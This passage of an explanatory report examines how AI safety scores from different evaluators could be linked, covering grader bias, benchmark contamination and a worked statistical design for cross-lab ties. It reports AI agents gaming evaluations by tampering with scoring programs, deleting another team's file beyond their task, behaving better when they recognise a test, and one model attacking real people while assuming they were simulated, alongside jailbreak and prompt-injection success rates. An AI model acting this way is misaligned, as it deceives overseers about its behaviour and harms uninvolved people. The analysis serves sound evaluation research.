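In another test, users tried to extract a password from the model's instructions. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 1.000, the maximum. Item response theory relates ability to the log-odds of success, which are infinite at a success rate of 100%, so the fitted ability has no upper limit. Any shift or stretch of the scale that keeps the three models far above the test's difficulty fits these scores equally well.

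A perfect score does put a likely upper limit on a model's failure rate. If a model passes all 100 independent questions on a test, its true failure rate is probably below 3%. But a model that fails 0.1% of the time and one that fails 2.9% of the time could both score 1.000, even though the second fails 29 times as often. The first would have a 90% chance of a perfect score and the second a 5% chance. A slightly harder password test did separate the models to some extent, so it would have been more useful for linking.

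#### A grader that is harder on some models

OpenAI's main jailbreak test contained 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, and an AI grader scored how harmful the answers were. The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. Researchers read a large selection of the errors and concluded that the grader had caused most of this gap.

The grader tended to score blunt refusals correctly and subtle ones incorrectly. In one prompt, a landlord wanted help to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities without admitting the reason. The grader marked Sonnet 4's refusal as safe but failed Opus 4's answer, which described lawful criteria that apply equally to every applicant. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models. In the formula, this is a difference in I, and OpenAI could find it only because people checked the grader's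 work.

OpenAI reported the average over the 10% most harmful results, where 1 means completely safe. This method suits a test of rare, serious failures, but it probably made the grader's errors count for more. Suppose a model answers all 1,200 prompts safely but the grader wrongly gives 36 answers the worst possible mark, 0. The average over all the answers would be 0.97. But the worst tenth, 120 answers, would include all 36 errors, so the reported score would be 0.70.

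Scores also depend on the mix of disguises a test uses for harmful requests. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions about how people did something harmful in the past. OpenAI's o3 resisted those better and failed mostly on encoded text. A test with more historical questions would favour o3, and one with more encoded text would probably favour Claude. The Claude models also resisted some requests in less common languages, apparently because they didn't understand them, and a better model could lose that protection.

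OpenAI's tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) show how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and hallucinated more. In an invented example with 100 questions, model X refuses 70, gets 18 right and gets 12 wrong, while model Y refuses 10, gets 50 right and gets 40 wrong. Evaluators with the same transcripts could report a big lead for X if they counted wrong answers, a big lead for Y if they counted right answers, or hardly any difference if they compared error rates on the questions each model answered (40% and 44%).

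Better graders and an agreed rule would remove some of these problems but wouldn't put the two companies' results on one scale. Six shared models could support a rough concordance between the tests, but Costa's calculations suggest that with so few, evaluators could detect only large errors in its slope.

### One evaluator and twenty models

Using a single evaluator is the simplest way to avoid differences between evaluators. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 17 benchmarks that the security company writes and runs itself. One of them measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For 20 models, the tracker gives the cheating rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

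Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using.

| Model or group | Developer | Cheating rate |
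|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The large differences between models are convincing within these scenarios, because differences in tasks or graders between evaluators cannot explain why one model cheats in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8%. Rates also vary widely within a company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, which cheats in 8.0% of runs, so a company's name is a poor guide to a model's score.

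The small differences are much less certain. If a model always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, its rate would be 4%. That is more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models, so a single scenario could explain their ranking. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

Repeating each run more often would not solve this. Suppose a model reliably cheats in 4% of the scenarios Gray Swan might have written. A random selection of 25 would contain no such scenario 36% of the time, exactly one 38% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. The model's measured rate could easily be 0%, 4% or 8%, however often Gray Swan repeated each run. Linking error sets the same kind of limit in PISA.

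As with any single harness, it's impossible to tell from the results alone whether this one puts a particular developer's models at a disadvantage. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but according to Faisal it also sells private tests to AI developers. The policy may protect the results from commercial pressure, but it doesn't address accidental bias in the harness.

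The models' ranking also depends on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports that a single attempt has a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance for GPT-6.2 Astra. With 15 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting past Gemini's safeguards at least once and a 19% chance for GPT's. Both pairs of figures describe the same safeguards, so a reader who compares results from two evaluators has to know how many attempts each one allowed.

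Other evaluators also measure cheating, with different results. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran each model 475 times on hacking tasks and counted as cheating any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%.

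OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in the UK figures but less in Gray Swan's comparison of the newest models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the UK figures are for older models, and hacking tasks reward agents for getting around restrictions, so agents may be more likely to take a banned shortcut there than in an office task. The results also depend on how evaluators detect cheating. NIST warns that its published figures show what its transcript-analysis tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model, because the tool can miss cases.

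If both evaluators tested some of the same models, an analyst could at least check whether they ranked those models in the same order. The evaluators can't easily exchange tasks, because Gray Swan protects its scores by keeping its tasks private and out of training data. Other evaluators would need the company's help to use those tasks as anchors.

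## Where does the comparison with geodesy fail for safety scores?

Even if Gray Swan and UK AISI exchanged tasks and tested the same models, they would lack much of what makes a co-location site work. Geodesists have a common unit, and the ground doesn't change its behaviour because somebody is measuring it. Evaluators can't count on either. Some of the resulting problems have decent remedies, and geodesists face milder versions of several. (The comparisons with geodesy are inferences.)

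### Nobody can survey a safety score

A local tie gives the offset between two instruments. Because it is measured by a largely separate method, it can also expose errors in either technique.

Evaluators hardly need to survey the offset between the things they measure. Two graders can mark exactly the same text, and two harnesses can run identical copies of a model, so the offset is zero, with no survey error.

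The second job is the difficult one. If one grader passes 84% of a set of answers and another passes 66%, no instrument can show which is closer to the truth. The nearest substitute is an expert who reads the answers. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of medical chats, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A response passed if it pointed out that information was missing, expressed suitable doubt or asked a question. Four AI models responded to all 50 conversations, and the same four models then served as graders. Two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50 responses without knowing which model had written them:

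| Grader | Share of the 50 responses passed |
|---|---|
| Clinician O | 52% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Clinician G | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

The clinicians disagreed on 13 responses. Judging by their pass rates, G passed 11 of these and O passed the other 2, so they differed mainly in strictness. Afrasyab suggests that both standards may be defensible, because one clinician may want a chatbot to ask questions before it advises, while the other accepts conditional advice that admits uncertainty. Evaluators could settle this by convention, as geodesists settle orientation, and write down which standard applies, but graders would still have to apply it in the same way.

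Adding more AI graders is a poor substitute for experts. All four AI graders passed 31 of the 50 responses, but clinician O failed 8 of those and clinician G failed 5. Comparing AI graders with each other can't reveal errors they all share, just as comparing successive frames that all take their origin from SLR can't reveal an error common to all SLR data.

For some tasks a program can check the outcome, such as whether an agent deleted a file. Such a check is closer to a survey because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time of scoring. But a program checks only what its author thought of, and the test programs in a well-known coding benchmark rejected many correct solutions, as described below.

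Geodesists also struggle with their independent check. Half of the ties between GNSS and VLBI are off by more than 5 mm. But 5 mm is the same length at Wettzell as at Yarragadee, whereas the gap between two graders depends on which responses they grade. The 18-point gap between the two clinicians applies to these 50 responses, and it could be 5 points on a set where the right behaviour was more obvious. Better grading can reduce this problem but not remove it.

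### Safety is more than one quantity

Like a safety score, a position consists of several numbers, but a position's numbers share a unit and combine by a fixed rule. If a station moves 3 mm east and 4 mm up, it has moved 5 mm in total, and that distance is the same whichever way the axes point. Safety scores have no such rule for how many leaked addresses equal one harmful answer.

This would matter little if all the aspects of safety rose and fell together. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests in nine areas on 121 models and found that they don't. These are some of the scores, where 100 is best:

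| Model | Overall | Resisting jailbreaks | Privacy | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 69.4 | 87.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | 80.0 | 98.5 | 78.7 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 73.6 | 69.6 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 51.4 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.3 | 99.5 | 48.4 | 79.6 |

Claude 4.5 and Gemma 4 have the same overall score but are 25 points apart on jailbreaks. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the overall score rose by 3.8 points while the privacy score fell by 21.7.

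Across all the models, resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the willingness to answer harmless requests. A model that resists attacks well therefore tends to refuse more innocent questions, although one score accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. Privacy was nearly unrelated to most other areas, with an average correlation of 0.13 regardless of sign. Reading and science scores in PISA, with their correlation of 0.87, were far more closely related. (Some areas of AI safety do go together. Models that make fewer false statements also tend to write more secure code, with a correlation of 0.73.)

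The overall score is the average of nine area scores, each on a scale from 0 to 100, but these scales don't share a unit. One privacy test measures the correlation between a model's judgements and people's, which Deniz and colleagues convert from the range −1 to 1 into the range 0 to 1. A model whose judgements were uncorrelated with people's would therefore get half marks, while a model that never refused would get zero on a test of refusing harmful requests.

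The choice of weights also affects the ranking. Deniz and colleagues tried six sets of weights for different users, such as hospitals and programmers. Among the top 15 models, an average of 27% of pairs changed order between one set and another, and GPT-4o moved by as many as 13 places. In defence of a single score, they report that broad tiers of models stayed fairly stable under 10,000 random sets of weights. Their rank correlation implies that about 11% of pairs were in a different order than under equal weights. A single score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't show which of the top models is safest.

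A better remedy is to link each property separately, much as geodesists estimate a station's position, velocity and seasonal motion separately, each with its own constraints. But a property may have to be divided further. Within a jailbreak test, the gap between a model's best and worst category averaged 47 points. If two evaluators shared only tasks that hide a request in code, the conversion between their scores might be badly wrong for tasks that use role-play. Scores for refusing openly harmful requests varied less between categories, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points compared with 17.8 for jailbreaks, so fewer links might be enough for that property.

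### Graders that favour some models

A grader who is equally strict with every model does little harm, because one correction fixes all the scores. OpenAI's exercise with Anthropic had already found a grader that made more errors on one developer's models. Afrasyab's study allows a closer look, because every AI grader marked the responses of every model, including its own. The table shows the percentage of responses passed:

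| Model that responded | Graded by GPT-5.5 | Graded by Opus 4.8 | Graded by Grok 4.3 | Graded by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 78 | 67 | 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 78 | 74 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 56 | 72 |
| All four | 84 | 81 | 72 | 76 |

GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own responses, 16 points more than the other graders' average of 70%. It was also about 5 points more lenient than the others when grading the other three models, so the remaining 11 points suggest that it favoured its own responses. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Opus. Gemini's bias is easy to miss because it was a fairly strict grader in general, and its pass rate for its own responses was only 5 points higher than the other graders' average.

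The evidence is only suggestive. Afrasyab fitted a single same-company effect for all four graders and got 0.35 in log-odds, enough to raise a pass rate from 80% to 85%. To test whether this could be chance, he recalculated the effect for each of the 24 ways of matching the four graders to the four models as their "own". The real matching gave the most extreme result, so p = 1/24, or about 0.04, which is the lowest value the design could produce. For GPT-5.5 alone, the effect was not significant.

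Even so, the choice of grader changed the ranking. GPT-5.5 ranked second best, with a 14% failure rate, when it was the only grader. It fell to third, with a 30% failure rate, when only the other three companies' graders were used, not far ahead of Gemini at 33%.

Afrasyab recommends excluding graders from the same company as the model, but warns that this doesn't put the models on a common scale, because a different trio then grades each model. The exclusion removes the most lenient grader for GPT-5.5 and the strictest for Grok. Judging by the bottom row of the table, the graders left for Grok pass about 80% of responses and those left for GPT-5.5 about 76%. Without same-company graders, the failure rates are 21% for Grok and 30% for GPT-5.5, so roughly 4 of the 9 percentage points between them may come from the graders.

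It works better to keep all the graders for all the models and estimate each grader's general leniency and the same-company effect together. In the formula for evaluators and models, leniency belongs to H and the same-company effect to I. The ranking of the four models also stayed the same when Afrasyab dropped any one grader from the panel. But the study had only one model and one grader per company, so it can't show whether a grader scores its company's model higher because of the shared company or because the model's style resembles its own. If style is the reason, graders from other companies could have the same bias.

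Other results suggest that the problem may be smaller elsewhere. *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that two newer Claude models scored transcripts less than 0.2 points higher on a 10-point scale when told that Claude had written them. This small effect of the label doesn't rule out a preference for a familiar style. Deniz and colleagues scored their whole set of tests with two general-purpose graders, which agreed almost perfectly in every area. Grader choice may matter less where the criteria are clear than in a test of something as subtle as expressing doubt.

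Part of the disagreement in the medical study also came from poor tasks. The automatic deletion sometimes left a question that a model could still answer, or a request to rewrite a text, where doubt isn't the right response. All four graders agreed on 88% of responses where important information was missing, but on only 56% of responses to rewriting and administrative requests. Better tasks would reduce the disagreement between AI graders, but might not bring them closer to the clinicians, since the gap between graders and clinicians was larger on the good tasks.

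In geodesy, some errors affect every station that uses a technique, such as a scale error in VLBI, and others affect only one station, such as a misplaced reference point. Errors at individual stations tend to average out over many sites because nothing pushes them all in the same direction. A grader's bias toward one developer's models would shift scores in the same direction on every task, so adding tasks would make the result look more precise without reducing the bias.

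### Tasks that wear out

SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly an anchor can deteriorate. This coding benchmark contains 500 real bugs from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the old code, and its fix must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

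OpenAI had re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many had hidden tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function name that the description never mentioned. The 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so if no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

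A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that requires a name missing from the problem description. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a parameter from a later version of the software, which the hidden test required but the description didn't ask for. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the 6.0-point rise in the best score over six months. OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31 solutions, but a rise of that size needn't reflect better programming.

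OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. But OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered, which we would need to know to compare developers. Equal exposure would raise every model's score by a similar amount, but a developer whose model had seen more of the problems would have an advantage. Outsiders can't work this out from what developers disclose. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 index of developers' transparency, which found that none of the major developers adequately disclosed the overlap between their training data and the tests.

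Answers can also leak to a model during the test. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information online, but some of its answers have appeared in papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model can come across them in its search results. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

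For safety, the direction of the error depends on what the test measures. In a test of dangerous capabilities, exposure to the test makes a model look more capable than it is, so the evaluator overestimates the risk. In a test of propensity, a model that has learned to refuse a published list of harmful requests looks safer than it is.

OpenAI recommends that benchmark creators password-protect their files or include canary strings, unique text that lets developers find the files in training data and remove them. It also recommends having experts write tasks privately. In the meantime, it has switched to a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's own check found some exposure in that benchmark too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

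Private tasks should last longer, although evaluators who test a closed model normally have to send the tasks to its developer's servers. Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check, and expert review can miss flaws, as it did in SWE-bench Verified despite three reviews per problem. As a compromise, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a confidential panel or approved auditors inspect material that is too risky to publish.

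The harness around an anchor can also change. Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", runs 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its own harness in February 2026. Two scores under the same benchmark name may therefore come from different instruments, much like GNSS coordinates from before and after an antenna change.

Publishing a benchmark task can change how the next generation of models responds to it, whereas publishing a geodetic station's coordinates doesn't move the station. A popular task also tends to become less useful as more copies of it and its solution circulate, unlike a station, which becomes more useful as its record grows. Stations can drift too, as the telescope at Ny-Ålesund did when it rose faster than predicted, but a neighbouring GNSS antenna had recorded the faster motion. Evaluators could get a similar check by writing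 new tasks of the same kind and comparing the results with those on the old tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's own figures suggest that its models often recognize tests and are doing so more often. In an automated audit, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to passages from the company's system card quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

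These rates don't show how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction, and cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about either. If recognising a test made every model behave better by the same amount, in log-odds, comparisons between models would survive. A small experiment suggests that this isn't so. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

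| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −0.2 |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −1.9 |

The older model took the shortcut 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the line, and 7.6 times as often with it. An evaluator whose tasks look like tests would therefore report a much bigger improvement than one whose tasks look like ordinary work. peralice did the research in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and a single task can't show how general the effect is. But no single correction for the harness could remove an effect like this.

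A model may also behave worse in a test than in ordinary use if it believes nobody real can get hurt, so a measured failure rate is not necessarily a lower limit. During a cybersecurity test by UK AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

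Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even though it could be play-acting. They have good reason, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Their advice makes bad results usable but doesn't help with good ones. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. The cause could be improved training or recognition of the test, and either would be expected to improve the score. If two organisations that know these models well can't agree on the cause, an analyst who has only the published scores can't correct for it.

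Geodesy has no counterpart to this problem. A radio telescope sags by the same amount whether or not surveyors are watching.

### The tested version may not be the one people use

Most evaluators send their tasks through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to a model. Most people use a website or an app, which adds its own instructions, filters and tools. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the ChatGPT website with the API for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, BBQ (on social bias) and SafetyBench (on several kinds of safety), and asked each question three times in each of four setups, using the website and the API with web search on and off. They collected all 4,812 responses within one week.

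| Benchmark and setting | Correct through the website | Correct through the API | Website minus API |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 79.1% | 81.9% | −2.8 points |
| BBQ, search | 75.9% | 77.8% | −1.9 points |
| SafetyBench, no search | 85.9% | 88.5% | −2.6 points |
| SafetyBench, search | 84.4% | 80.6% | +3.8 points |

On SafetyBench, search raised the API's error rate from 11.5% to 19.4% but the website's only from 14.1% to 15.6%. The website therefore did worse than the API without search but better with search.

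Much of the variation between individual responses was random. When the researchers repeated the questions, the model answered between 6% and 21% of them inconsistently, depending on the setting. For SafetyBench without search, two responses to the same question disagreed 4% of the time within the API, 8% within the website and 10% between the two. The interface therefore adds some variation beyond chance, but not much. The audit covers only one model, so it can't show whether other developers' products would differ in the same way. Multiple-choice questions may also miss larger differences in what a model writes or does.

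Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that detect risky requests, such as those about cybersecurity. Anthropic's apps automatically send such requests to the company's most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time, but the API doesn't do this by default. An evaluator who used Fable 5 in the app as a reference model for hacking tests would therefore partly be measuring Opus 4.8. The results could change when Anthropic released a newer Opus model, even if Fable 5 stayed the same.

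Anthropic also found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on its website, claude.ai. Those instructions don't apply when a developer uses the API with different ones, so a test through the API could find a weakness that mostly doesn't show up in a test on the website, and both results would be correct.

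This problem, unlike test recognition, has a close parallel in geodesy and a workable remedy. Geodesists measure the offset between a GNSS antenna and its permanent marker, and evaluators can measure the offset between an API and a website by running the same tasks through both. For SafetyBench, the offset from API to website would be −2.6 points without search and +3.8 points with it. Evaluators would need a separate offset for each configuration and a new measurement whenever the product changed. Products can change quickly; Anthropic altered one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of publishing the system card.

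## How would a tie between developers be designed, and how precise would it be?

Two developers could measure the offset between their safety tests by running both tests on the same models. Neither would have to give the other its own model, because both could test a third model instead.

A tie could work like this (the design is an inference from geodesy and educational testing, not a published proposal):

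1. The developers agree on one narrow property, such as how often an agent changes files that it has no permission to touch.
2. They choose a set of reference models and a set of anchor tasks.
3. Every developer runs the reference models and its own model on the anchor tasks, using its normal harness and grader.
4. Every developer puts some of the transcripts into a shared pool, and every grader marks the whole pool.
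5. An analyst uses the results for the reference models to estimate the offsets between the tests, and then converts the scores of the developers' own models.

A developer that also wants to convert scores from its own private tasks would have to run the reference models on those tasks too. The offset would then include differences between the tasks as well as between harnesses and graders, so it would be more likely to vary from one model to another.

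### Choosing the reference models

Open-weight models suit this role because every evaluator can keep an identical copy that no company can update or withdraw. But identical copies can still behave differently. The government institutes that ran the joint tests of Llama 3.1 and of agents now call their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that a model can run in a degraded state because of compressed weights, software bugs or a wrongly formatted prompt, especially when evaluators host it themselves. It recommends checking that results are broadly consistent with published ones.

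In a tie, evaluators should make that check on something other than the anchor tasks. If Lab B adjusted its set-up until a reference model got the same safety score as at Lab A, it would erase the offset that the tie is meant to measure. A short mathematics test with a known result would reveal a faulty copy without this risk.

The reference models should cover the whole range of scores, to reveal a difference in unit as well as a shift. Costa estimates that finding a 10% error in the slope would take roughly 23 to 31 models. Models that fail often may be hard to find. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) used "abliterated" models, copies of ordinary models with the tendency to refuse removed. Pairing an ordinary model with its abliterated copy would easily extend the range, but the copy may not fail the way real products do, which would make it a poor reference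 sample.

The best closed models may also behave differently from any open model. The set should therefore include recent models from several developers. Evaluators should replace only part of it at a time, so that the remaining models link the old set to the new.

### Anchor tasks and a shared pool of transcripts

Anchor tasks have to stay out of training data, but a developer that runs them will see them. The developers could reduce the risk of a leak into training data by keeping the tasks away from staff who train models and by replacing some of them every round. For example, if they replaced 40 of 100 tasks, the other 60 would link the two rounds, and they could publish the 40 old ones for outsiders to inspect. A government programme for secret tests already exists. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST will test models on data that they could not have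 seen in advance, starting with models that process both images and text.

Developers also shouldn't adjust their harnesses to suit the anchor tasks. NAAIMES describes using the same tasks for tuning and for final results as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and keeping the rest for the final measurement. Anchor tasks would all belong to the second group, because an offset measured on tasks used for tuning might not apply to other tasks.

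The shared transcripts show how much of an offset comes from grading. Suppose two graders mark the same 400 transcripts. Both fail 46, grader A alone fails another 2, and grader B alone fails another 26. A therefore fails 12% of the transcripts and B fails 18%, a difference of 0.48 in log-odds. If the total offset between the two labs is 0.81, the remaining 0.33 presumably comes from their harnesses.

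Sharing transcripts also makes the comparison much more precise. The difference of 6 percentage points has a standard error of 1.3 points, because only the 28 disagreements contribute to it. If each grader had marked a different 400 transcripts, the standard error would have been 2.5 points, and the labs would have needed almost four times as many transcripts to match the shared pool's precision.

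NAAIMES goes further and advises evaluators always to use the same graders when they compare models, although it allows prompts to differ. Its advice covers automated capability tests and leaves out tests of propensity and of agents, but the reasoning applies to those too. Developers could follow this advice by having one common grader mark everyone's transcripts. They would still need results from their own graders to convert scores they have already published.

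### Six links instead of fifteen

Six developers form 15 pairs. If each pair chose its own shared model and both members tested it, the developers would need 30 sets of runs. If all six tested the same reference model, six sets would connect every pair, and the model would serve as a hub, as GNSS does in geodesy. Adding a seventh developer would then take one more set, compared with 12 more under the pairwise arrangement.

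Errors in a hub can't be detected from the hub's results alone. If the offset from A to B is 0.8 and from B to C is −0.3, then the offset from A to C is 0.5 by arithmetic, however badly the reference models represent real products. A few direct ties would provide a check. If A and C tested each other's released models and found an offset of 0.9, they would know something was wrong, perhaps because the reference models don't behave like the models people use.

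### A worked example

Suppose that Lab A reports unsafe behaviour in 4% of runs for its own model, and Lab B reports 8% for its own. Both labs also test two reference models. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Model | Lab A's result | Lab B's result | Offset in log-odds, B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own model | 4% | – | – |
| B's own model | – | 8% | – |
| Reference model 1 | 10% | 20% | 0.81 |
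| Reference model 2 | 5% | 6% | 0.19 |

With only the first reference model, the calculation is

offset = ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.10/0.90) = −1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81

B's model on A's scale = ln(0.08/0.92) − 0.81 = −2.44 − 0.81 = −3.25

A log-odds of −3.25 corresponds to a failure rate of 3.7%. On A's scale, B's model is slightly safer than A's, although it had looked twice as dangerous.

The labs also need to know how certain this is. If the runs are independent, a failure rate p measured in n runs has a standard error in log-odds of

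1 / √(n·p·(1 − p))

With 500 runs per figure, the four figures contribute these errors:

| Figure | Number of failures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A's own model, 4% | 20 | 0.23 |
| B's own model, 8% | 40 | 0.16 |
| Reference model 1 at Lab A, 10% | 50 | 0.15 |
| Reference model 1 at Lab B, 20% | 100 | 0.11 |
| All four combined | | 0.34 |

The labs' own models differ by 0.08 with a standard error of 0.34, so the result doesn't show which is safer. On A's scale, the failure rate of B's model could plausibly be anywhere between 2.3% and 5.9%. Anyone who compared 4% with 8% directly would have found a gap of 2.6 standard errors and concluded, without good reason, that A's model was safer.

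The smallest failure rate adds the most uncertainty, because the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures. Reference models that fail often therefore give a more precise offset. If the true difference were 0.08, the labs would need about 39,000 runs per figure for it to be statistically significant.

### When the offsets disagree

The second reference model gives an offset of only 0.19, which would make the failure rate of B's model 6.7% on A's scale instead of 3.7%. The two offsets differ by 0.62, or 1.8 standard errors with 500 runs per figure, so the disagreement could be due to chance. If the labs did 2,000 runs per figure and got the same percentages, the offsets would differ by 3.7 standard errors. That would rule out treating the two tests as versions of one scale with a constant shift between them.

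With only two reference models, the labs can't tell why the offsets differ. B's test might have a different unit, in which case multiplying its scores by a slope would correct the difference, or the change of harness might affect the two models differently. The labs would need at least a third model to check the first explanation.

If the offset varies irregularly, more reference models help only up to a point. Suppose that it varies between models with a standard deviation of τ. Testing K reference models gives a good estimate of the average offset, but the offset that applies to B's new model still differs from that average by an unknown amount. The standard error of the comparison is then

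√(τ²·(1 + 1/K) + sampling variance)

The table illustrates this with ten reference models and 2,000 runs per figure. A's model again has a failure rate of 4%. The last column gives the lowest converted rate at which B's model would be significantly worse.

| Variation in the offset (τ) | Smallest significant difference in log-odds | Rate at which B's model is clearly worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 5.3% |
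| 0.2 | 0.50 | 6.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 9.0% |

If 2,000 runs confirmed the two offsets in the example, the estimate of τ would be about 0.4, though two models are far too few to estimate it well. A tie that varied this much could still detect a threefold difference in failure rates between models, but it couldn't rank models whose rates differ by a factor of two.

This calculation assumes that each lab treats its own model much as it treats the reference models. If A's grader favoured A's model by 0.35, the effect that Afrasyab estimated for graders from the same company, the comparison would be off by 0.35, and reference models from other companies would not reveal the error. (If both graders favoured their own company's model equally, the effects would cancel.) The shared transcripts should therefore include unlabelled ones from each developer's own model.

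### How many tasks, and what zero failures permit

The standard errors above also assume 500 independent runs. If a lab runs 50 tasks ten times each, and each task almost always gives the same result when repeated, it effectively has only 50 observations. The combined standard error could then rise from 0.34 to about 1.1, although some of the added error would cancel if both labs used the same tasks.

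*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the tasks in the test, while generalised accuracy is performance on all tasks of that kind. Generalised accuracy is less certain, because a different selection of tasks might have given a different result. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Claims about which developer's model is safer are nearly always about generalised accuracy.

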